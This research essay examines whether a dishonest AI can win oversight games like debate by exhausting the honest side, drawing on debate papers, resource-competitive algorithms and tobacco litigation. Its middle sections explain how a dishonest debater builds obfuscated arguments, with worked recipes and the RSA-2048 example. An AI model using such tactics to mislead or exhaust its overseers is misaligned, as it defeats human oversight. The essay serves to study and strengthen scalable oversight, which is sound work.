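# Can a dishonest AI win oversight games by exhausting the honest side's resources?

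## How raising the cost of refutation can win an oversight game

An oversight game is a contest with fixed rules in which AI systems or people argue before a weaker judge, so that the judge can reach a correct verdict. The best-known example is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges. Lawsuits and some blockchain disputes have a similar structure. In all of them, the honest side, which defends the correct answer, has a burden, which is the computation, money, time or calls on the judge it must use to win. If the burden grows beyond what the honest side has, the dishonest side wins by exhaustion, even if the judge never believes a false statement.

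### Why the judge needs a second party

AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for it cannot check alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many small choices, each with several plausible options, and has to respect norms that the task instructions don't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then picking the most surprising one to analyze. Even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly, and training a model takes many such judgments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of contracts and laws, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A human lawyer would have to read every line of a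 drafted contract to grade a single training example.

A second AI can shrink the judge's task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

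### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

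The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend a whole set of statements while a critic needs to find only one flaw. Irving and his coauthors built this into the rules of the game. A competitive debater loses points for leaving an argument unanswered, but an AI debater can win by refuting any one of its opponent's arguments. A debate therefore follows a single path down the tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. They compared debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score once two champions have finished the game.

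"AI Safety via Debate" treats its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as an empirical one and reports a small test. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Both debaters ran the same search, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move, so the experiment did not test what happens when one side has less computing power than the other.

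### What unlimited computation hid

In their theoretical model, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They proved that debate with optimal play can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks answers, without a debate, can settle only problems in NP, which is presumably a much smaller class.

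One of the paper's examples shows how refuting a false claim can take far more work than judging the dispute. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ, and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too. Bob names it, Alice splits that half again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For n = 200, the judge only has to do some addition and one easy test. But to be sure of naming a false half each time, Bob has to know the true counts, and the best algorithm the paper cites for computing them needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200 that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

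The proof is unaffected, because it gives both debaters arbitrary computational power. Irving and his coauthors called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies he cannot refute, and they proposed using two copies of one model. But as Li and colleagues recount, equally matched debaters with limited computation can still run into obfuscated arguments, which both sides know contain an error that neither can feasibly locate.

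Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a reason to doubt that future AI will be strong enough to make the assumption nearly true. A widely held thesis in computer science is that a (quantum) Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physical computer, so even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. They expect AI's advantage over people to come more from what it has learned about the world than from raw computation.

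### Completeness, soundness and the oracle

Two guarantees, completeness and soundness, describe what a debate protocol achieves, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify both in their 2023 paper. Completeness means that the honest defender of a true claim wins with probability at least c, whatever the other side does. Soundness means that an honest critic can hold a false claim's chance of acceptance to at most s. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them.

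Either guarantee can fail in practice if the honest side runs out of resources, whether as a defender answering objections or as a critic looking for the flaw.

These models represent the judge with a human-judgment oracle, a black box that answers one simple question per call. A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning, where checking whether a given study has a clear methodological flaw takes one call. The debaters may predict a human's answers without using human time, so only the judge's own calls count as human judgments. The model can therefore measure human judgments separately from the debaters' computation. The 2018 definition limited the judge's running time but not the debaters', so a protocol could be complete and sound even if no existing machine could carry out the honest strategy.

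### Deception and exhaustion

A dishonest side can win by deceiving the judge into ruling for a false claim that looks true. In training, each wrong verdict can lead to many mistakes by the debaters. Lechner and colleagues constructed learning problems in which debaters make at most d mistakes under a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes when k of the judge's verdicts are corrupt. Having several judges vote, or giving judges better instructions, may reduce the number of wrong verdicts.

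Neither remedy addresses exhaustion, where the judge would rule correctly on every question put to her, but the honest side lacks the resources to put the decisive question to her. It may lack the computation to find the error, the money to keep arguing, or the time to finish before a deadline. The judge's attention can also run out, a problem Irving and colleagues foresaw when they suggested training a model to stand in for the human in most debates. Some of these resources can be converted into others, though an hour of a particular expert's attention is harder to buy than computation. Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Bankrupting DoS Attackers*, note that people who flood servers with junk requests can rent machines on the black market, while defenders can rent capacity in the cloud, so a contest over computation becomes a contest over money.

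### The arithmetic of claim and refutation

Suppose a false claim costs a to make and b to refute. An attacker with budget A can make A/a claims, and the defender needs (A/a) × b to refute them all. For example, an attacker with $10,000 can make 1,000 claims at $10 each.

| Cost of refuting one claim | Defender needs | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50,000 | $5.00 |
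| $10 | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| $2 | $2,000 | $0.20 |

In the first row, an attacker can ruin a defender who has four times as much money. In the last row, the defender has the advantage, but a defender with exactly $2,000 still loses if the attacker finds another $10,000. When the ratio b/a is fixed, a ratio that favors the defender makes exhaustion more expensive for the attacker but never impossible.

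The formula assumes that every claim needs an answer. Under the 2018 rules, exposing one flaw is enough, so if the honest side knows where the flaw is, its burden would fall from one b per claim to a single b. If it has to search, the burden again grows with the number of claims. If one false step is hidden at random among 1,000 and each step costs $50 to check, finding it costs about $25,000 on average and up to $50,000.

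For the same honest critic and the same lie, the size of b also depends on what the rules accept as a refutation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of language models trained by debate, reports that verification is significantly harder when the critic has to derive the right answer independently than when it only has to identify a local error.

### How the burden grows

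Let T be the resources the attacker uses, and let f(T) be the burden this forces on the honest side. In the table above, f(T) is a straight line with slope b/a, but other rules can produce other curves. The figures below leave out constant factors, except that the last row assumes a fixed burden of 50.

| Growth of the burden | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Attacker's cost to exhaust a budget of 1,000 |
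|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, T | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | just over 1,000 |
| Square root, √T | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | just over 1,000,000 |
| Logarithmic, log₂ T | 7 | 13 | 20 | over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Constant | 50 | 50 | 50 | impossible |

How the honest side's costs grow with the attacker's spending matters most when the attacker is rich. In a small dispute, the constants can matter more. If the attacker spends T dollars, a defense that costs one cent for each of those dollars is cheaper than one that costs √T dollars until T reaches 10,000.

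Computer scientists who design networks already study functions of this kind, under the name resource-competitive analysis. *Resource-Competitive Algorithms* (Bender, Dani and colleagues, 2015) surveys the field and defines an algorithm as resource-competitive if no honest participant spends more than f(T) + τ in resources, where τ is the amount needed to do the job when nobody attacks. The designer wants f to grow slowly and τ to be small.

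The worked example is radio jamming. Alice wants to send Bob a message. Time is divided into slots, and sending, listening or jamming in a slot takes one unit of energy. If Alice and Bob just keep trying, an attacker who jams T sending slots makes each of them spend 2T + 2 units. They do better by acting at random. Suppose there are 10,000 slots and each of them is active in any given slot with probability 3%, so that each spends about 300 units. Even if the attacker jams half the slots, Alice and Bob can expect to both be active in four or five of the open ones, and the chance that this never happens is about 1%. To stop them reliably, the attacker has to spend more than 5,000 units against their 300 each, and the energy each of them needs grows with √T.

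In this scheme, though, Bob asks for another round after a failed one by sending a signal in one slot, and the attacker can fake that signal. The attacker can therefore spend one unit of energy to make Alice run a whole new round. *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense* (King, Pettie and colleagues, 2012) addresses this by requiring whoever wants another round to keep signaling through many slots, and more of them each time. Alice and Bob's expected energy use then grows as T^0.62, which is faster than a square root, but this bound holds even when the attacker fakes requests.

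Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same principle to servers under attack. Their server charges 1 for the first request, 2 for the second and so on, and resets the price when it estimates that an honest request has come in. Before a reset, n junk requests cost the attacker about n²/2, so a million units buys only about 1,400 requests. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, the server and its g honest users together pay on the order of √(T(g + 1)) + (g + 1), where T is the attacker's spending. Filtering alone is not enough, they argue, because even a filter that stops 99.9% of bad requests leaves a cost proportional to T. They also prove that no pricing algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) proves a similar square-root lower bound for a class of defenses against Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants.

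The results apply only partly to oversight games. A jammer must spend energy, and a server can charge for requests. But a false claim in a debate may take almost no effort to write, and the effort needed to refute it depends on its content. Unless the rules charge for claims, for instance by requiring a bond that the claimant forfeits if the claim fails, T need not rise with the number of false claims.

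### Absolute and relative bounds

A burden bound is a limit that the rules guarantee on the honest side's burden. It is absolute if it does not depend on the resources the opponent uses, and relative if it grows with them. Research on AI debate has produced both kinds. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues cap the honest debater's computation at an amount set by the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. Their 2026 protocol, prover-estimator debate, lets an honest critic win on average with effort comparable to the opponent's.

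A bound relative to the attacker's spending, T, can be more useful than an absolute bound. A guarantee that a dispute will never cost more than $50,000 doesn't help a party with only $10,000, whereas a burden of √T dollars stays below $50,000 until the attacker has spent $2.5 billion. Relative bounds that grow in proportion to T are much weaker, since they protect only a party that can keep pace with its opponent's spending. Two copies of one model with equal computing budgets can do so, but an individual in a lawsuit against a large company usually can't.

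## The obfuscated arguments found in human debate experiments

The 2018 debate proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computation, who can always find the error in a false argument. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles and found cases where the honest debater knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't say where. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the problem that no change to the rules had solved.

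### Experts debating before laypeople

Two people who understood physics well debated a question before a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could mislead the judge. The debaters stood in for future AI systems that know more than their overseers. A company that pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers, and an AI system trained on a layperson's approval has the same incentive.

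Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue over whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. Such questions need little mathematics, but smart and attentive judges often get them wrong. The team learned to avoid questions like one about slinkies, where videos showed what happens but nobody could explain why.

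At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but the debates didn't work reliably with better judges either, even when those judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a case. The team then set a target that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

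### Changing the rules to stop tricks

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with another question. The honest debater knew where the weak point was but couldn't keep the discussion on it.

So the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches a maximum depth. The judge rules on the last, narrowest disagreement, and whoever wins it wins the debate. This is a form of recursive debate, which splits a claim into subclaims and repeats the process on one of them until the judge can decide directly.

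Closing off one trick tended to expose another. By the end of 2020 the list included these:

| Dishonest debater's trick | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Rounds that narrow to one disputed claim |
| Shifting the meaning of an ambiguous phrase | Cross-examination |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
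| Returning to the same question without end | A debater pays a little of its score to choose the next topic |
| Exaggerating a probability, such as 99.99% for 98% | A score for accurate probabilities replaces a simple win or loss |

Endless repetition is a plain case of exhaustion, because the judge believes nothing false but the debate never reaches a claim simple enough to rule on. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is unusable. The payment rule makes stalling expensive. An honest debater who knows where the error is can pay for a few choices of topic to reach it, then win back more than the choices cost. If a dishonest debater keeps questioning a correct argument, they pay each time and find no error.

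### Cross-examination

Short claims are easy to make ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could use the first meaning when the honest side challenged the increase, and the second when it challenged the spill. Explaining this to the judge in 250 characters didn't work reliably.

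Cross-examination stops a dishonest debater from choosing whichever meaning of an ambiguous term is convenient at the time. The system saves a copy of each debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it consistently says that the iceberg includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If it consistently says that the iceberg excludes the air, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the answers vary, the honest debater can ask the question about ten times and show the judge two answers that contradict each other. The judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes, so the questioning takes very little of the judge's time.

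Since people can't be copied, the team used approximations. One was to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. This required good faith, because a losing debater could demand replays forever. Another used teams of two, in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practice debates. They also proved that, in theory, it extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Like the 2018 result, this proof assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

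### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. If no energy is lost, both must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But Barnes could also use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue for the wrong answer. Barnes was fairly sure this argument failed but couldn't find the faulty step.

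A judge might have found the perpetual-motion argument more convincing, but the team didn't want to rely on that because the judge would have to weigh two large arguments in an unfamiliar field. Under the rules at the time, the judge was to treat an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win, or at least force a draw, with any argument so long or confusing that neither side could find the flaw.

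Barnes and Christiano later called these "obfuscated arguments". A few faulty steps are enough to invalidate such an argument, but the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, checking one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and checking 100 different steps at random has a 1 in 10 chance. A judge who initially thought the argument was equally likely to have one such error or none should still put the chance of an error at 47% after checking 100 steps and finding nothing wrong.

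Recursive debate was supposed to make this search short. Ten rounds of halving can narrow about 1,000 steps to the one with the error if the honest debater knows in each round which half contains it. A debater who has to guess each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error, so a whole debate does no better than checking one step at random. The penalty for choosing a topic then hurts the honest side, which incurs it in every round and nearly always ends at a true claim.

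A correct argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. An honest debater may need 1,000 steps to support a true conclusion, and the dishonest debater can reply that one of them must be wrong, without saying which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a defender who trusts it, a critic who doesn't, and a few steps that all pass inspection. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found an error, some false claims will be accepted and the debate loses soundness. The judge could instead reject every argument that a critic says contains a hidden error, but this would also reject true claims, so the debate would lose completeness.

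### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest side has to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second is true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The honest side has to find out whether A is true to know which one to attack, so the dishonest side picks an A that neither side can settle.

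The dishonest side can then defend either assertion the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds, the full argument has 1,024 end points, only one of which is false. But nobody has to write out the full argument in a recursive debate, so the dishonest side writes only two claims per round, about 20 in all. The honest side faces either ten questions it can't answer or more than 1,000 end points to check.

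The dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and should help the dishonest debater's case if accepted. After doing this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

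Numerical claims allow a similar trick. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, both debaters can count certain objects exactly in small ranges but only estimate the count in large ones. The dishonest debater overstates the total by, say, eight, and splits the excess between the two halves of the range so that it fits the estimates. The honest debater has to guess which half to dispute, and each guess discards about half of the remaining error. After three guesses, the remaining error is about one object. After ten, the disputed range has less than a 1% chance of containing any error.

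### The primality example

Prime numbers give a stark example of the gap between knowing that a claim is false and being able to refute it. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime. The test takes a few multiplications and doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13.

A dishonest debater can defend the claim that 91 is prime by dividing the numbers from 2 to 90 into nine intervals (2 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on) and asserting of each that it contains no factor of 91. Two of these assertions are false. For a number as small as 91, the honest debater can easily check all nine.

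Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 instead, a 617-digit number whose makers multiplied two large primes and kept them secret. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The honest side runs a fast test, which takes roughly 2,000 squarings for a number of this size, and shows that RSA-2048 is composite. It also supplies a proof that the test is reliable.
2. The dishonest side picks a number X and asserts that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. It chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to lie on either side.
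3. The honest side knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but not which. If it could always tell which part of the range contained the smaller factor, about 1,000 such answers would pin that factor down. Reliably refuting the lie therefore means factoring the number.
4. The honest side guesses. The dishonest side divides the chosen range again, and the debate ends at some number that almost certainly isn't a factor. The judge does the division and finds that the dishonest side was right about that number.

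*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a version in which the dishonest side lists many intervals at once. At most two of them contain a factor, and the honest side has to check them all. The dishonest side only has to write the list, but checking it takes a computation that RSA-2048's makers designed to be infeasible. The rules limit the length of the debate and the judge's reading time, but not the computation the honest side has to do.

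The dishonest side can also make the same kind of complaint in return, claiming that the proof in step 1 contains an error that nobody has located. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would work in practice. The proof is short enough for the honest side to argue that someone would have found an error if there were one, whereas nobody would expect to find a factor of RSA-2048 by looking. They offer the example as a simplified illustration. An obfuscated argument is harder to answer when the honest side can't make this comparison.

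*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another defense, in which the honest side multiplies two primes of its own, gives the product to a fresh copy of the opponent, and asks which intervals contain a factor. The honest side knows the factors, so it can catch the copy bluffing. This works only if the honest side can create a problem together with its solution, which for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions is as hard as solving the puzzle. If the copy admits it doesn't know, that counts against the opponent only if the judge has some reason to think the two problems are equally hard.

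### How strong the evidence is

Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people can often construct such arguments in ordinary language. They reported that they could do it for all the physics questions they had been studying, and published three examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each one, the early splits don't reveal which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim. Obfuscation also works in free-text debates, though a dishonest debater needs it less there because they can still be evasive or ambiguous.

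These are worked examples by people who knew the questions well. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had written and reviewed several such arguments and concluded that someone could become good at writing them with practice. Barnes could sometimes sense that a mechanics argument was suspicious, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but did not expect to be able to do this in quantum physics. In August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters.

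The debaters were also people, not trained models. Training might make a dishonest model far better than a person at writing obfuscated arguments, but it might also make an honest model better at finding the errors. The examples are good evidence that the 2020 rules had a gap, since an honest debater could know the right answer and still have no winning move. We can't infer much from them about how often trained models would exploit that gap.

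### Why the obvious replies reject true arguments

Honest arguments written for a layperson are often long, depend on every step, and don't follow the reasoning that led anyone to the conclusion. Obfuscated arguments have the same features, so a judge would find it hard to tell the two apart by form. An expert may reach an answer through shortcuts learned from experience, then have to replace each one with steps the judge can follow. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano published already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The two sides' confidence in its individual end points never differed by more than about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 99% confident in each of 100 independent steps should give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being free of errors.

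The judge could instead reject any argument the honest side can't assess. Whoever defends an argument would have to show that a capable critic would have found any error in it. This rule would reject the claim about the factors of RSA-2048 and keep the proof of the primality test. It would also reject true arguments whenever the defender's confidence rests on experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may be right that an approach leads to trouble but have no step-by-step argument for it. A reader suggested a second debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano's side thought this was the obvious next step but expected it to run into the same difficulty.

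The loss could be large for AI systems, because much of what they know comes from patterns in data. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In a debate, the model could defend the rule by claiming that it worked on the first half of the data and on the second half, and inviting the opponent to challenge either claim. Neither debater remembers the results for each example, so neither can say which half to examine. The honest argument for a true claim is then as hard to check as an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano were looking for ways to let humans inspect what a model has learned, but Barnes told Filan that they had no ideas that seemed likely to work.

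Another option is to accept only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full, in language the judge understands. The honest side can then read every step and point to the error. Barnes and Christiano agree that this works, but it gives up the original goal of settling questions whose full arguments are too large to write down. It also removes much of the reason for a recursive debate, since a model trained to imitate the judge could check every step. A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, develops this option.

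Finally, the judge could demand robust arguments, which stay correct unless many steps fail. If an argument of 1,000 steps is wrong only when at least 100 of them are, 50 random checks will find an error in a wrong argument more than 99% of the time. The honest side doesn't need to know where the errors are. Prover-estimator debate, in which the critic answers with probabilities, relies on a related condition, and a further protocol limits how fragile an argument may be. But a mathematical proof in which every step is necessary isn't robust, even if every step is right. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short enough or robust enough to check in these ways.

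## American tobacco lawsuits: outspending smokers' claims

The debaters in the physics experiments sometimes couldn't find an error they knew was there, but a party to a lawsuit can know exactly what evidence it needs and still lose because it can't pay to obtain and present it. American smokers and their families filed hundreds of suits against cigarette makers between 1954 and the early 1990s, and none of the plaintiffs won in the end (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021, *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*).

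The smokers' side was right that smoking causes lung cancer and that the companies knew more about the danger than they told the public, though the companies disputed both facts for decades. Honest juries could still disagree about whether a company should pay a particular smoker, so a smoker's defeat doesn't prove that the company won because it spent more.

### A policy of never settling

A company facing a single claim for $400,000 would normally settle if a trial cost more than that, but cigarette makers worried about the claims that might follow. In 1980, lawyers for R.J. Reynolds explained that if the industry lost or settled any case, thousands of other claimants might come forward, and even small payments to all of them would be prohibitive. An executive, J.F. Hind, had written in 1977 that the industry should "refuse to settle any case for any amount". If paying one $400,000 claim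 would attract 1,000 similar ones, a company could lose $400 million, so spending $10 million to defeat the first claim could make sense.

Anyone who sued had to be ready for a full trial and every possible appeal. Most early plaintiffs hired lawyers who worked alone, usually for a contingency fee, which is a share of the damages if the client wins and nothing otherwise. A lawyer working on these terms often pays the expenses of the case in the meantime, so the companies could end a suit by exhausting the lawyer's resources.

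J. Michael Jordan, an outside lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, described this strategy in a confidential memo in April 1988, after a California lawyer agreed to drop his cases against the industry. Jordan wrote that the companies' aggressive pre-trial questioning made such suits extremely expensive, particularly for lawyers working alone. Paraphrasing General Patton, he added that they had won not by spending all of Reynolds's money, "but by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his". The memo became public in a New Jersey case, and Judge Lechner quoted it in *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1993).

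### How discovery raised the cost

Discovery is the pre-trial stage in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath, in sessions called depositions. Smokers needed discovery because the best evidence of what a company knew was in its own files, but the same rules let the company investigate the smoker.

Tobacco industry lawyers questioned one plaintiff, Rose Cipollone, for four days, asking, among other things, whether she bit her fingernails and when her father-in-law had died. Guardino and Daynard's *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct* describes 1982 training materials in which the manufacturer Brown & Williamson advised its lawyers to start with distant acquaintances, such as former co-workers and high school friends, and work inward to the family. In another case, investigators traced a plaintiff's former hairdresser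 through marriage and divorce records.

Some of these inquiries had a legitimate purpose, since a smoker who had known the risks had a weaker claim and a chemical at work might have caused the illness. But Brown & Williamson's materials also recommended interviewing every witness in each category, even if the answers only repeated what investigators already knew. Such repetitive interviews added little to the defense but raised the other side's costs if its lawyers had to follow up.

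The companies were much less forthcoming about their own records. They claimed that documents were privileged, meaning legally protected as confidential communications with lawyers, and made it hard to question their employees. They also obtained protective orders, which barred a plaintiff's lawyers from sharing what they found with lawyers in similar cases. Each plaintiff's lawyer had to start again, while a company could reuse its experts, research and experience in every suit.

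### Cipollone: a $400,000 verdict that nobody collected

In 1983, three New Jersey law firms agreed to share the work of suing cigarette makers and took on eight cases. By late 1992 they had spent about $1.2 million on expenses and more than $5 million worth of lawyers' and paralegals' time. The companies had taken 292 days of depositions, and the plaintiffs had taken 107. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent about a day and a half preparing for each of these 399 days, so preparing for and attending depositions took roughly 1,000 of their working days.

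Each extra day the companies spent on questioning thus created about two and a half days of work for the plaintiffs' side, so this part of the burden grew in direct proportion to the companies' effort.

*Cipollone v. Liggett Group* was the first of the eight to reach a verdict. Rose Cipollone died of lung cancer in 1984, and her husband, Antonio, continued the suit. In June 1988, after a four-month trial, the jury found that the manufacturer Liggett should have warned smokers of the risks before 1966. It also found Rose Cipollone 80% responsible for her illness, as Judge Stern recounted in *Smith v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1993). New Jersey law barred damages for anyone more than 50% at fault, so her estate received nothing. The jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy but awarded Antonio Cipollone $400,000 because Liggett's advertisements had promised that its cigarettes were safe.

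The verdict was the first to hold a cigarette company liable in a smoker's death, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Held Liable in Smoking Death*. The companies then went back to court to argue that Antonio Cipollone should pay part of about $235,000 in costs, such as transcripts and witnesses' travel.

Both sides appealed, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial. In June 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law on cigarette labels blocked some claims about inadequate warnings after 1969, but allowed claims of fraud and broken promises. The family could have tried the case again but dropped it in November 1992. The suit had lasted nine years and involved more than 100 motions (formal requests for a ruling). Their lawyer, Marc Edell, said it "had become a financial drag".

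Edell's firm estimated what the case had cost from the late pre-trial stage onward:

| Stage | Expenses | Lawyers' and paralegals' time |
|---|---|---|
| Through the trial | more than $500,000 | about $2 million |
| After the trial | about $150,000 | more than $900,000 |

The expenses alone exceeded the award. If the lawyers took a third of what remained after expenses, they would have needed an award of more than $9 million to be paid for their time, even if they were certain to win.

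### Haines: the lawyers ask to leave

Twelve days after the family dropped *Cipollone*, Edell's firm, Budd Larner, asked permission to withdraw from another of the eight cases. Susan Haines had filed it in 1984 on behalf of the estate of Peter Rossi, who had smoked for 40 years and died of lung cancer. The case had not yet reached trial, but it had gone to a federal appeals court over research documents that the companies wanted to withhold. The companies had already questioned Haines's expert witness Jeffrey Harris for 22 days and wanted to question him again. They had also named 26 experts of their own.

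The firm argued that the suit had become an unreasonable financial burden and would probably cost more than it could win. Haines replied that the judge should ask why it cost so much. She argued that in a war of attrition, a plaintiff would always run out of resources before the companies noticed any loss. She asked the judge to limit the companies' depositions and expert witnesses so that her lawyers could afford a fair trial.

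Judge Lechner refused to let the firm, Budd Larner, withdraw from the case. It had given its total spending on eight cases but no figure for this one, and work already done for *Cipollone* would make a second trial cheaper. No other lawyer would take the case, even though Budd Larner offered to waive its past expenses. The firm had also accepted the risk of losing by agreeing to a contingency fee. The judge wrote that if Jordan's memo reflected the companies' attitude, that attitude was "intolerable". But the ruling did not limit how much the companies could make Haines's lawyers spend.

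A trial judge let the lawyers withdraw from *Smith*, a state case brought by the same group of firms, but an appeals court reversed that order in August 1993 and sent the matter back for more evidence. Stern wrote that the lawyers could withdraw if the likely damages, multiplied by the chance of winning them, were substantially less than the cost of the remaining work. With $2.5 million of work remaining, as in *Cipollone*, and a one in four chance of winning, the case would need likely damages of about $10 million to break even.

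The two courts also disagreed about the effect on future cases. Judge Lechner thought that if lawyers could abandon unprofitable cases, people who couldn't pay by the hour would lose access to the courts. Charles Wolfram, a law professor who supported the firms, replied that forcing lawyers to stay would discourage them from taking difficult cases and give defendants even more reason to run up costs. Both concerns are plausible. A wealthy defendant benefits from making the case expensive whether the lawyer stays or leaves, and only a limit on costs, as Haines had proposed, would change that.

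### How much can cost explain?

Henderson and Twerski (2010) argue in *Reaching Equilibrium in Tobacco Litigation* that smokers failed because their chance of winning was too low to justify the expense, not because their lawyers lacked resources. A law firm that represents tobacco companies supported their research, while Daynard, on the other side, led a project that helped people sue tobacco companies.

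The law did favor the companies. In 1965 an influential summary of American injury law listed good tobacco, good whiskey and good butter among products that are not unreasonably dangerous merely because they can harm people. Some judges dismissed claims, reasoning that everyone knew smoking was harmful. Juries often blamed smokers for choosing to smoke, as in *Cipollone*.

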